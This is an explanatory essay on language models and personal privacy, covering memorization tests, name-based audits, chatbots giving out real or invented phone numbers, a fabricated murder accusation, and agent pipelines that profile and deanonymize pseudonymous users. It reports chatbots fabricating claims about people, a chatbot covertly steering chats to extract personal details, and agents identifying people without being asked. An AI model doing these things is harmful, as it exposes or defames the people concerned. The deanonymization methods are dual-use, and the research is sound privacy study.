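Suppose the prompt is "Write to Odile Brannock at" and her address is odile.brannock@tidemail.example. All 13 letters before the @ sign appear in the prompt. The domain, "tidemail", has eight letters, and the longest run it shares with the prompt is two letters, the "il" in "Odile". The overlap between the address and the prompt is therefore (13 + 2) / (13 + 8), or 0.71. A model that has never seen the address would only need to guess the email provider to produce it.

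If her address were ferrygrump@tidemail.example, the part before the @ would have ten letters and share no run longer than one letter with the prompt. The overlap would be (1 + 2) / (10 + 8), or about 0.17, so a correct answer would be good evidence of memorization.

For phone numbers, the measure uses only digits. If a page gives a ten-digit fax number and the phone number differs only in the last digit, the overlap is 0.9.

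Luo and colleagues count a correct answer as evidence of memorization only when the overlap is low, and at low overlap the success rate fell to nearly zero in all 32 languages. The test items came from mC4, a public web dataset on which all three of their models were trained. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, correctly produced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. Half of the correct phone numbers were French, which the researchers attribute to the many near-identical numbers in the French data.

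The attack that starts from a name did even worse. The largest model gave the right email address in about 0.06% of attempts. Roughly 80% of the correct addresses were at Gmail, typically the person's name followed by the domain, which someone could have guessed without a model. The few correct phone numbers were all in Russian, and in each case the digits were part of an email address already in the prompt.

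The most persuasive evidence comes from samples outside the training data. Luo and colleagues ran the same tests on 16,826 comparable samples whose email addresses did not appear in that data, and the success rate rose with overlap in almost exactly the same way as it did for the training samples. If the models had produced most of the correct answers from memory, they should have done clearly better on the training samples.

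### How far this result carries

The drop towards zero comes from three older multilingual models and one dataset. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J on the Enron emails, where it reproduced 333 addresses, or 0.95%. Overlap averaged 0.77 for correct answers and 0.55 for wrong ones, a much narrower gap than in the multilingual models. Luo and colleagues don't report the success rate among low-overlap addresses, so this test doesn't show that GPT-J's correct answers disappear without the clues.

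Their main test also doesn't separate items by how often they occur in the training data. In the results of Makhlouf and colleagues, the recovery rate for phone numbers was nearly 20 times higher for the most repeated group. Guessing can produce some real Enron addresses, because many follow the pattern of first name, last name and company, and some real phone numbers, because an employer's numbers often share their first digits. But a lucky guess should be about as likely for a number that occurs once as for one that occurs 50 times, so the higher rate for repeated numbers is what one would expect if the model had memorized them. The low rate for rare items may come mostly from guessing.

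This also helps explain why success rates on GPT-J vary widely. The rate is about 1% when averaged over tens of thousands of addresses, most of which occur only a few times. Studies that pick a few hundred people, or give the model longer passages, can get much higher rates.

The translation results for phone numbers are the hardest to reconcile with the critique. With English prompts, GPT-J reproduced 16.5% of the phone numbers that Nazare and colleagues tested, compared with 0.23% for the largest model in Luo's study. Nazare and colleagues did not control for clues, so GPT-J may have worked out some of these from a nearby fax number. But translation leaves digits unchanged, so the French prompts should contain the same clues. GPT-J wrote a phone number in response to about half of the French prompts, but only 18 were correct, compared with 495 in English. Most of its correct answers therefore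 seem to have depended on the exact English wording, which points to memorization. GPT-J might instead be worse at using clues in French, though copying digits shouldn't require much French.

The results for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because their developers haven't published the training data, so outsiders can't confirm that the models saw these pages. The email addresses that survived translation could come from memory shared across languages, as Nazare and colleagues believe, or from names that look the same in English and French.

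In the multilingual study, Luo and colleagues asked the largest model for lists of phone numbers without naming anyone, and it produced 2,074 that they counted as real. The prompt gave at most a country code, so overlap with the prompt can't explain them. The researchers consider the leakage negligible because these were only about 0.3% of the candidates, and some may be chance matches. A list of numbers without names would also be of little use to someone conducting surveillance.

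The overlap test can show that a correct answer is weak evidence of memorization, but it can't show that the model didn't memorize the item. If Odile's email address is her name at a common provider, the test will never count it as memorized, even if it appeared a thousand times in the training data. The comparison with unseen items deals with this problem for the dataset as a whole but not for any one address.

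The critique is strongest when a model produces an email address from only a name. It is weaker for phone numbers and for anything that occurs dozens of times in the training data. The *Hubble* experiment, in which models learned random ID strings, supports this. A model is more likely to guess Odile's email address correctly than to recall her phone number.

### What is known for current large models

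The newest models tested in these extraction experiments came out in 2024, and much of the evidence comes from GPT-J, a 2021 model. The largest model tested that has public training data has 20 billion parameters. Experiments on small open models can't show whether today's models, which are far larger but also train on far more text, memorize more or fewer private details.

Several of the studies also leave out post-training. Nakka and colleagues and Luo and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to refuse requests or hold a conversation. Cheng and colleagues tested commercial models with safeguards and report that the safeguards made little difference to their attack. The attack had its highest success rate, 65.6%, on GPT-4o, the newest OpenAI model they tested. Developers have had two years since then to change their training and filters, so that figure may no longer hold for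 current models.

Cheng's results show that large commercial models could give real contact details for people whose jobs put those details on the web. About 23% of the details the researchers traced were on consumer information sites, many of which exist to collect and publish personal data. The test did not include people with little public presence. Without the training data, the researchers also could not tell whether a model had memorized a detail or guessed it correctly. Audits in which researchers ask commercial chatbots about named people are closer to the situation of someone like Odile.

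## What chatbots say about named people

Someone who types Odile Brannock's name into a chatbot has less to work with than someone running an extraction attack, who might prompt the model with a passage of its training text or a list of her colleagues' details. The chatbot's answer also depends on any filters and web search the company has added. It may still contain true information about her, but the user has to work out where it came from.

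### An audit by name

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested what eight models associate with a person's name. Three were small open-weight models and five were commercial, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok-3. The 50 attributes they tested, from eye color to convictions, came from Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. For each attribute they used up to five template sentences, such as the person's name followed by "lives in" or "is based in".

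Commercial chat services don't let outsiders measure the probability a model assigns to a given sentence. The researchers worked around this by giving only the first two characters of the true answer and having the model complete the word. For Odile, one probe would read "Odile Brannock lives in Sa". Each template also runs with 20 random two-letter fragments, so an attribute with one true answer takes 105 probes. Software then ranks the answers by how often they appear and how probable they are, and subtracts the results the model gives when "this person" replaces the name. The confidence score is high when one answer dominates.

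The researchers ran the audit on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Most models were much more confident about the famous people. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave the famous people's birth dates with a precision of at least 0.83, whereas a random date would be right less than once in 35,000 tries. Commercial models also gave public figures' religion, party membership and sexual orientation, often with a precision above 0.8.

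High confidence didn't guarantee a right answer. Several models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for phone number. The models averaged a confidence of 0.57 and a precision of 0.02 when asked which websites a person had accounts on.

For ordinary people, 303 EU residents each entered their own name, picked three attributes and marked GPT-4o's answers right or wrong. The top answer was right 45% of the time. Eleven attributes reached at least 60%:

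| Attribute | People who chose it | Top answer right | Said the fact was online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye color | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Hair color | 43 | 72% | 65% |
| Facial hair | 14 | 71% | 50% |
| Awards received | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 30 | 63% | 73% |
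| Country of citizenship | 28 | 62% | 62% |
| Place of education | 10 | 60% | 50% |

The evidence for some of the eleven items on the list is weak. "Awards received" is based on only three people. "Number of people killed" is based on eight, for whom the right answer was presumably zero, which is also the models' usual default.

GPT-4o did badly on the facts that would help someone find or contact a person. It got none of the four phone numbers, none of the nine medical conditions and 2 of the 30 occupations right. It got 7 of 24 residences right when given the first two letters.

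Participants called only 4% of the answers a privacy violation, and 68% described their reaction as neutral. Yet 72% said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. Saying yes in a survey takes little effort, but people can also be calm about a correct eye color and still want a say in what models generate about them later. In a separate survey, people worried most about phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions, but fewer than 3% of the people who tested GPT-4o chose phone number, and fewer than 3% chose medical condition.

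### Why a right answer doesn't prove memory

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot on 100 people with Finnish women's names, none of whom appears in the training data. In this invented example, 98 are women, 92 grew up speaking Finnish and 75 have blue eyes. A program that looks only at the name and always answers "female, Finnish, blue" is right 98, 92 and 75 times. If the three traits are independent, it gets all three right for about 68 people, because 0.98 × 0.92 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68.

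Now suppose a model scores 98, 93 and 77. Whether that is impressive depends on the base rate, the score that guessing would achieve. With a as the model's accuracy and b as the base rate, a simple measure of what the model adds is the share of the guesser's errors that it removes:

gain = (a − b) / (1 − b)

Of two possible guessers, one uses the name and the other ignores it. The one that ignores it guesses sex at random, gives "German" as the native language because that is the EU's most common mother tongue, and gives "brown" as the eye color.

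| Attribute | Model | Guess without the name | Gain | Guess from the name | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% | 50% | 0.96 | 98% | 0 |
| Native language | 93% | 1% | 0.93 | 92% | 0.13 |
| Eye color | 77% | 15% | 0.73 | 75% | 0.08 |

The model appears to hold information about each woman when compared with a guesser that ignores names, but it has almost no advantage over a guesser that uses them. Someone conducting surveillance who types in a name already has that clue, so an answer inferred only from the name adds very little.

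One way Staufer and Morehouse check for guessing is to compare the models' answers about real people with their answers about invented names. A nonexistent person has no true eye color, so this comparison measures only confidence, not accuracy. They also reasoned that a model that always gave the most common answer would be wrong about people with rarer traits. GPT-4o stayed fairly accurate for blue-eyed, lesbian and gay participants, which they found hard to explain by naive guessing. This is evidence against guessing that ignores names, but a model that guessed from names would still be right about most blue-eyed Finns, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out.

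The two-letter hint can also give away the answer. As the paper describes them, the random fragments always contain a vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr" never come up at random. An eye-color probe ends in "bl" only if the participant entered an answer beginning with those letters, and "blue" is the obvious completion. Subtracting the answers for "this person" should cancel some of this help, but the ranking gives more weight to how often an answer appears than to its probability, so some of the help probably remains.

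Two other results point in different directions:

- **Facts that were online.** Answers were right 60.8% of the time for facts that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that inference isn't the whole story. But sex or gender, which a name usually gives away, makes up about a fifth of the online facts. Occupation is a better test, since it is hard to guess from a name. Of the 30 people who chose it, 25 said theirs was online, and GPT-4o got two right.
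- **Names that reveal a background.** Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for those who thought it didn't. That gap is nearly as wide as the one for online facts, and reading the name explains it directly.

The famous people's birth dates are the strongest evidence of memorization, because even someone given the day would have to guess the month and year correctly. GPT-4o also gave the correct birth dates of two ordinary participants, about 4% of those who tested it. That is well above chance, so the model's weights may hold facts about a few ordinary participants.

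Staufer and Morehouse argue that the distinction matters less to the person concerned, because the model attaches the claim to their name either way. That is fair with regard to reputation, but the distinction is decisive for what a trained model adds to a watcher's knowledge. On this evidence, GPT-4o's weights held a good deal of information about public figures and little about most other people beyond what their names suggest. The test used the API, which has fewer safety filters than the chatbot, and gave the model only a name. A query that added Odile's town or trade might bring out more.

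In a March follow-up, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) report the same experiments and are much firmer about their limits. They conclude that nobody can tell from the output alone whether a correct answer came from a memorized record, cues, a combination of indirect identifiers or population averages. They complain that some readers had treated a correct answer as proof of memorization.

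The follow-up also lists practical obstacles. Many people share a name, and a model may attribute a celebrity's details to someone with a similar name. Adding a town helps identify the right person but can push the model towards stereotypes about the town. Jobs and addresses change. The probes exist only in English and in Latin script. When a chatbot searches the web, its answer to the same question can change within a week, so the researchers want audit tools to record the prompts, model version and time.

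### Private phone numbers in chatbot answers

In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review on several cases of chatbots giving out real people's phone numbers to strangers. Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke* (2026) is a Slovenian edition of her report.

In March, a stranger messaged an Israeli software developer on WhatsApp asking for help with an account at Paybox, a payment app. The stranger sent a screenshot of Gemini, Google's chatbot, giving the developer's private number as Paybox customer support. The developer has never worked for Paybox, which doesn't offer support on WhatsApp. When he asked Gemini for Paybox's support number, it gave him a different person's number. When Guo asked, it gave the number of a credit card company that works with Paybox.

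The developer found that someone had posted his number on a local question-and-answer site in 2015. The number may therefore have come from the model's weights or from a live search that found the old page, and nobody has established which. The chatbot made up the number's connection to Paybox.

In an April case closer to surveillance, a doctoral student at the University of Washington got Gemini to give out a colleague's private number. Gemini is unlikely to have invented a correct number for the right person, but it is unknown whether it recalled the number from its training data or retrieved it from elsewhere. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), a notice from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, says that Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva are studying how chatbots can be used to find personal information about individuals.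 Gizmodo (2026) reported that ChatGPT gave out the address and phone number of a Gizmodo reporter who was trying several chatbots, though the source of those details is also unknown.

Guo also cites a Reddit user who described a month of calls from people looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith, and who blamed Google's AI. The user didn't answer Guo's questions, so the story and the source of the phone number remain unconfirmed.

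Nobody knows how common this is. DeleteMe, a company that charges to remove personal data from the web, told Guo that customer queries mentioning generative AI had risen by 400% in seven months, to a few thousand, though it has a commercial interest in such numbers. It usefully separates two kinds of complaint: some people ask about themselves and see their real address, phone number and relatives, and others get plausible but wrong details for someone else.

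#### The Spanish engineer

The best-documented case, which Pérez Colomé (2026) reported in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*, came out on 20 November. Between August and October, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer received at least eight calls and messages meant for businesses. One woman wanted a refund from an online pharmacy. Others asked about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and where to get a car cleaned. Where the engineer could trace how people had got his number, the source was mostly Gemini Flash, a fast version of Google's model. In one case, ChatGPT had given it to a Russian looking for work as a cook.

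According to *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026), it is not known why the two chatbots mistakenly give out an engineer's mobile number. The engineer has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the chatbots are picking up numbers that appear next to businesses on web pages. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests instead that the models generate the number without any such record.

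A model can generate the same made-up phone number repeatedly because it doesn't give every digit the same probability. A Spanish mobile number that starts with 6 has eight more digits, so if every digit were equally likely, a particular number would come up about once in 100 million answers. If the model instead gave the most likely digit a probability of 0.5 at each position, the most likely number would come up with a probability of 0.5⁸, or about once in 256 answers. A stranger who owned that number would get calls meant for all sorts of businesses.

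It seems slightly more likely to me that the chatbots invented the number than that they memorized it, but the evidence is mixed. They gave it for a range of businesses, which suggests invention because an old listing would normally tie it to one firm. Products from two companies gave the same number, which better fits a shared web source, although models trained on similar text could invent the same one. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), Google told the newspaper that the number might be a hallucination (an invented answer), and an ordinary search for it found nothing. The empty search makes live retrieval less likely but can't rule out a page that has since disappeared.

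The error also exposed other people. One woman sent the engineer her name, her photograph and details of a gynecological treatment she was considering, because she thought she was writing to a clinic.

### Planted information

In other cases, the chatbot repeated a falsehood that was already on the web. *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, describes a test in which a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries soon repeated them as true. The speed suggests that they retrieved the post through live search, which can find a new post long before it could affect a model's weights.

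In *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, Rueda (2026) quotes Petrini on scammers who put fake customer service numbers online, which Google's summaries then displayed. Cuthbertson (2026), in *‘AI gave me your number’*, calls this tactic "poisoning". Someone with a grudge against Odile could use the same method to publish a false accusation for a chatbot to find.

### False accusations and the investigator

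The privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI over false statements about individuals. One, filed in 2024 with the Austrian data protection authority, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date.

The March 2025 complaint to the Norwegian authority concerned a private citizen who had asked ChatGPT who he was. The chatbot replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. The crimes and the prison term were fabricated, though the term was plausible because 21 years is Norway's longest ordinary sentence. According to noyb, the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The source of these details is unknown.

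ChatGPT stopped producing this story after OpenAI connected it to web search. noyb objects that the false association may still be in the model, where the man can't inspect it. Web search may therefore hide a fabrication without removing it. The man's rights to correction and deletion are a separate legal matter.

Such a mixture of true and false details would easily mislead an investigator. A landlord, journalist or police officer who checks the answer will probably start with the details that are easiest to verify. The town and the details about the children are correct, so the rest looks reliable. But those details are not evidence of the murder, which needs to be confirmed separately by a court record or a news report.

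Rare fabrications also add up when someone screens many people. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot which of 10,000 applicants have a criminal record. Fifty do, and the chatbot identifies 20 of them. It also invents a record for one in every thousand of the other applicants, or about ten people. A third of the 30 people it names therefore have no record, so the list's precision is 67%.

For some attributes, a wrong label is dangerous. GPT-4o's top answer for sexual orientation was wrong for 10 of the 61 people who tested it, even with a two-letter hint. In a country that punishes homosexuality, an official who used the model to sort people by sexual orientation would endanger them whether its answers were right or wrong.

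Asking a second chatbot is a poor way to check a phone number. Gemini and ChatGPT both gave the engineer's number, and most people who got the same answer from both would have believed they had the right restaurant.

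## Profiling and identifying people with a model and web search

A watcher who gives a chatbot only Odile Brannock's name can learn little beyond what the name suggests. Pasting in several years of comments she wrote under a nickname gives the chatbot much more information. Even if the model has memorized nothing about her, it can infer facts from the comments, search the web for people who fit them and propose a name.

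### Inferring facts from posts

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of the inference step in *Beyond Memorization*. They gathered 5,814 comments from 520 profiles on Reddit, where most people use nicknames, and asked nine models to infer eight facts about the writers, such as age, income and location. For instance, a writer who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver. GPT-4, the most accurate model, got 85.5% of the facts right on its first guess, including 86% of the locations.

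The researchers had no record of the true facts about the commenters, so they read the comments themselves, wrote down what they could infer, and scored the models on the answers they felt quite certain of. The 85.5% measures how closely GPT-4 matched careful human readers, and it leaves out everything the comments didn't reveal. The models differed more from human readers in cost and speed than in accuracy. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much and worked 240 times faster.

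Researchers also tested a chatbot that made friendly conversation while secretly steering the other party towards revealing their age, sex and home town. It got 59.2% of these right. For ethical reasons, the researchers used a second model to play the other party and told it to reveal nothing, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well the chatbot would work on real people.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that profiles people without a fixed list of questions. It uses four agents, which are models that can take actions as well as write text. One plans, one downloads posts through the platform's official interface, one extracts personal details, and one merges them and resolves contradictions. The researchers tested it on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments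 each, and it produced an average of 86 attributes per user. Fewer than 5% of the users had posted an explicit identifier, but many had revealed their background and where they lived. More than half of all the attributes concerned sensitive matters such as health or family.

Du and colleagues tested whether such a profile leads to a name by entering the attributes of ten users into LinkedIn's search filters. Fewer than five candidates remained for each user, and for one user, filtering by location, occupation, education and gender left a single person. The test can't show how often this would work, because it covered only ten users, chosen because they looked easiest to identify. The researchers also found that people who wrote about sensitive matters tended to share fewer identifying details, which gives them some protection.

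In the AutoProfiler experiment on Twitter, GPT-4 named 92% of the verified account holders from AutoProfiler's profiles, at a cost of $0.59 and about 30 seconds each. But the researchers had told GPT-4 that each target was a well-known public figure and let it use information it had memorized about famous people. This method wouldn't work on people who aren't famous.

Photographs can reveal a location in a similar way, and Du and colleagues expect image input to make a system like theirs stronger. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies on AI in open-source investigation, which uses publicly available sources to learn about someone or something. It lists image-based attacks on location privacy among the known risks, and reports that none of the papers presenting an investigation system tested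 for this kind of misuse.

### Collecting contact details from web pages

Some pages state the personal details a watcher wants, but reading thousands of them is difficult. Older scraping software looks for patterns such as an @ sign and works poorly on unusual layouts. In *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared such tools with ten language models on invented profile pages and on real pages of celebrities, physicians and computer science professors. The models did better in almost every case. On the invented pages, GPT-4 correctly extracted 100% of email addresses and 98% of phone numbers, while Vicuna, a small open-weight model, extracted 65% and 95%. All the models were less accurate on occupations and work histories than on contact details.

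An attacker with a list of addresses and a few facts about each person can use them for spear phishing, which is email fraud tailored to the recipient. Heiding and colleagues, whose work Lermen and colleagues summarize, had AI agents research targets on the public web. The agents produced comprehensive profiles of 88% of the targets, then wrote emails that people clicked on about as often as emails by human experts.

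### From posts to a name

In their agent study, which cost $1 to $4 per profile, Lermen and colleagues went from people's posts to their names. To be able to check the identifications, they chose users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their LinkedIn page in their profile. A model summarized each user's posts. The researchers then removed names, account names, personal web addresses and code repositories, and told an agent with web search to identify the person from the summary.

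They repeated the test on two groups of Reddit users and on scientists interviewed for Anthropic Interviewer, a public set of 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details before releasing the interviews. An agent could decline to give a name, and often did.

| Group | People | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users with a LinkedIn link | 338 | 226 | 25 | 90% |
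| Reddit users in academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 72% |
| Reddit users who had posted a résumé for review | 36 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 82% |

Precision is the share of the names the agent gave that were correct. Recall, the share of findable people the agent named correctly, was 67% for the Hacker News users and 25% for the résumé group, whose comments were mostly about general software engineering questions.

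The summaries still contained employers, universities, cities, local businesses and the names of colleagues. The researchers acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The scientists are the more realistic case, since they expected some anonymity. Their identities are not known for certain, so the researchers judged each match by hand and counted two as wrong because the interview contradicted the scientist's public record. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had earlier linked six of 24 interviews in the same set to specific scientific publications.

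Across all the professions in the set, the rate is far lower. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched for the people behind all 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if at least three of four runs produced the same person, which left 43 matches, or 3.4%. Of the 72 interviews that entered this check because a direct search had turned up an individual, 30 failed it. Someone who ran the search only once could not have told those 30 from the rest.

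### Matching accounts in bulk

An agent that searches the web is slow to test on thousands of people, and nobody can see how much of its success comes from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that compares two fixed collections of profiles. It has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model reads a person's posts and writes a short profile: city, job, pets, hobbies, strong opinions.
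2. **Search.** Software turns each profile into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that profiles with similar content get similar numbers. For each target it then picks the closest candidates, 100 in the first test.
3. **Reason.** A model reads those candidates and chooses the likeliest one. In the first test, a stronger model then checked the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** Each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the attacker keeps only matches above a chosen score. A higher cutoff gives fewer matches and a larger share of correct ones.

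The first test was to start from 987 real LinkedIn profiles, as a stalker might start from a known person, and find the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The second test split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later half, with a year's gap between them. The task was to find each person's later half among 10,000 candidates. The comparison method adapts a well-known 2008 attack in which Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

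The table gives recall when the attacker sets the cutoff so that 90% or 99% of the matches are right.

| Stages in use | Hacker News, 90% | Hacker News, 99% | Reddit halves, 90% | Reddit halves, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With the reasoning stage | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With a tournament to rank the matches | not used | not used | 67.3% | 38.4% |

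The main result is the rise from 0.1% to 45.1%. Most of it comes from the reasoning stage, since the search stage puts the right person on the shortlist but often fails to rank them first. The 45.1% may be somewhat high, because the researchers' own analysis of pool sizes gives 33.0% for the same number of candidates and the same precision. The Netflix method is also a weak baseline here, because it was designed for neat tables of ratings and had to work with whatever attributes a model could extract from people's comments.

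People are easier to identify when they have written more. In a third test, the system used only people's opinions about films to match their comments in Reddit's main film forum with their comments in smaller ones. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

#### A million candidates

Reddit has far more than 10,000 users, so the researchers estimated recall for larger pools. In the Hacker News test, recall at 90% precision was 90.0% with ten candidates, 68.3% with 1,000 and 55.2% with 89,000, an average drop of about nine percentage points for every tenfold increase. If that trend continues, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. The same extrapolation from the Reddit halves gives about 35% for a million.

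Lermen and colleagues call the Reddit estimate coarse and give it large margins of error. They extrapolated it from three pool sizes to one a hundred times larger than the largest of them. The Hacker News estimate is better supported, because a pool of a million is only about eleven times the largest they tested. Both estimates are biased towards people who are easy to find, and both assume that the right person is always in the pool.

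### When most accounts have no match

That last assumption rarely holds in practice. Someone who wants to connect the members of a protest forum to a company's staff list will find that most members don't work there. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what this does to precision:

Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Among those targets, the true-match rate T is the share the system identifies correctly, and the wrong-match rate M is the share it links to somebody else. The false-alarm rate F is the share of targets without a match for whom the system names someone anyway.

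Suppose a system correctly identifies 45% of the targets who have a match (T = 0.45), gives another 2% of them the wrong name (M = 0.02), and names 0.5% of the targets who have no match (F = 0.005). If half the targets have a match, precision is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.01 + 0.0025), or about 95%. If one in a hundred has a match, precision falls to 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.0002 + 0.00495), or about 47%, even though the system's error rates haven't changed. In a forum of 10,000 members, 100 of whom are on a company's staff list, the system would name 45 of them correctly, confuse two with a colleague, and attach a staff member's name to about 50 members who have no connection to the company. To get back to 90% precision without losing any correct matches, the attacker would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 50 in 10,000 to about 3.

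An attacker can reduce false matches by accepting only the most confident ones, but will then find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues report that their system still found about 9% of the findable people at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match. I doubt the system would be this precise in practice. Among a million targets, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine of them, so 90% precision allows only one wrong name. The experiment included only 5,000 people without a match, so the system must have produced no false matches among them at the chosen cutoff. Zero in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of about 6 in 10,000, which would mean about 600 wrong names among the million targets, alongside the nine correct ones.

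The researchers argue that their error rates, unlike their recall, should carry over to ordinary accounts, because a careful attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often there. Wen and Li's results give this some support. They tested 15 model setups on 822 invented interviews, each based on web pages about a real person. When the models were confident, 90% of the names they gave for professors were right, compared with 48% for actors. The models identified 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. These figures imply about six confident wrong names per 100 interviews in both groups, so the share of right names was lower for actors mainly because the models found fewer of them.

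Investigators who buy such a tool will find little published evidence on its error rate. More than twenty of the studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed name fabrication as a concern, but researchers had measured the fabrication rate from start to finish in only one open-source investigation system. It was 4%, under favorable conditions that others can't reproduce.

### Whether the models remembered the posts

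Hacker News and Reddit are probably in the training data of the models that Lermen and colleagues used, so the models might have recognized people from memorized posts. The researchers give three answers to this objection. First, the models did better when allowed to reason for longer, which memorization alone wouldn't explain: recall at 99% precision rose from 36.0% to 45.1% in the Hacker News test and from 1.4% to 2.8% in the film test. Second, they suspect that LinkedIn profiles are not in the training data. Third, they think it makes little difference to the people concerned whether the models remembered the posts, because models that did would remember those of most users of large platforms.

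The first two answers are fairly weak. Longer reasoning could also help a model use what it has stored. The Hacker News users in the test had put their LinkedIn addresses in their public profiles, so the training text may have included the link between the two accounts even if it did not include LinkedIn.

Wen and Li tested how well models could identify people with and without web search. Their subjects had all answered questions from the public on a Reddit forum, under their own identity and with links to pages about themselves. A model wrote a realistic interview about AI at work for each person, 822 in all, and the researchers removed the names. With search, the best five setups named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of cases. Without search, three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) named 15% to 28% correctly.

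According to the search logs, in about half of its correct identifications Kimi K3 put the person's name into a query before any result contained it. It had already guessed who the person was and was searching to confirm the guess. When the researchers reran those interviews without search, the model still identified 81% of the people correctly. In the other large group, where the name first appeared in a search result, it identified only 25% without search.

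Extraction tests look for exact strings, such as a phone number, so they would miss this kind of memory. The model has stored enough about a person to recognize a description of them without reproducing any sentence from its training data.

From memory alone, however, the models gave a watcher much less to act on. When Wen and Li counted only the answers that the models marked as confident, Kimi K3 identified 39.4% of the people with search and 12.3% without. GLM-5.3 Flash fell from 35.2% to 5.6% without search. For both models, over 93% of the confident answers were still right. But DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident without search. Only 55% of the answers it marked "very high" were right, compared with 99% with search.

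The people in this test had a public presence, and more than a third were journalists, filmmakers or company founders. The instructions for writing the interviews also asked for as many of each person's details as would fit naturally. This is one reason the models did so much better here than on the real interviews, where the confirmed total was 3.4%. A model is much less likely to recognize Odile from memory, since her public presence consists of a few directory entries and a choir.

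### Linking records without a request

In these experiments, the model was always asked to identify someone. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents identify people without being asked. The agents received two tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without, and exactly one person appeared in both. They were asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the shared person's records in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of data, and GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%. Linking would be harder in real data, because the test tables had only ten rows each and always contained a match, but an analyst could still learn someone's name without looking for it.

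Ko and colleagues also used two older releases of supposedly anonymous data. Given only two slightly altered film ratings per person and a pool of 1,000 Netflix users, GPT-5 picked the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the 2008 method. The researchers then chose 40 search histories from a set that the internet company AOL published in 2006, which still circulates and can't be withdrawn. They excluded histories in which people had searched for themselves. An agent with web search identified ten people, and the researchers could confirm each from public sources. They had picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or hobbies, so the one-quarter success rate can't be applied to the whole set.

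### Defenses for text that is already online

Odile could delete her comments, edit them, or rely on the forum and the AI companies to protect her. Researchers have tested some of these defenses much more thoroughly than others.

#### Rewriting the text

Organizations that publish interviews or chat logs usually run software that masks names, places and dates, but it leaves most of the clues in place. A job, a project and a span of years can identify someone even if the software detects none of those words as sensitive. In the 2023 study by Staab and colleagues, masking every location the software could find reduced GPT-4's accuracy at inferring people's locations from 86% to 55%. Wen and Li tried a similar tool on 143 of their interviews. In 85.3% of these, at least one of the 12 model setups they tested still identified the person.

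Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some models flagged the contradictions as transcript errors and still named the right person.

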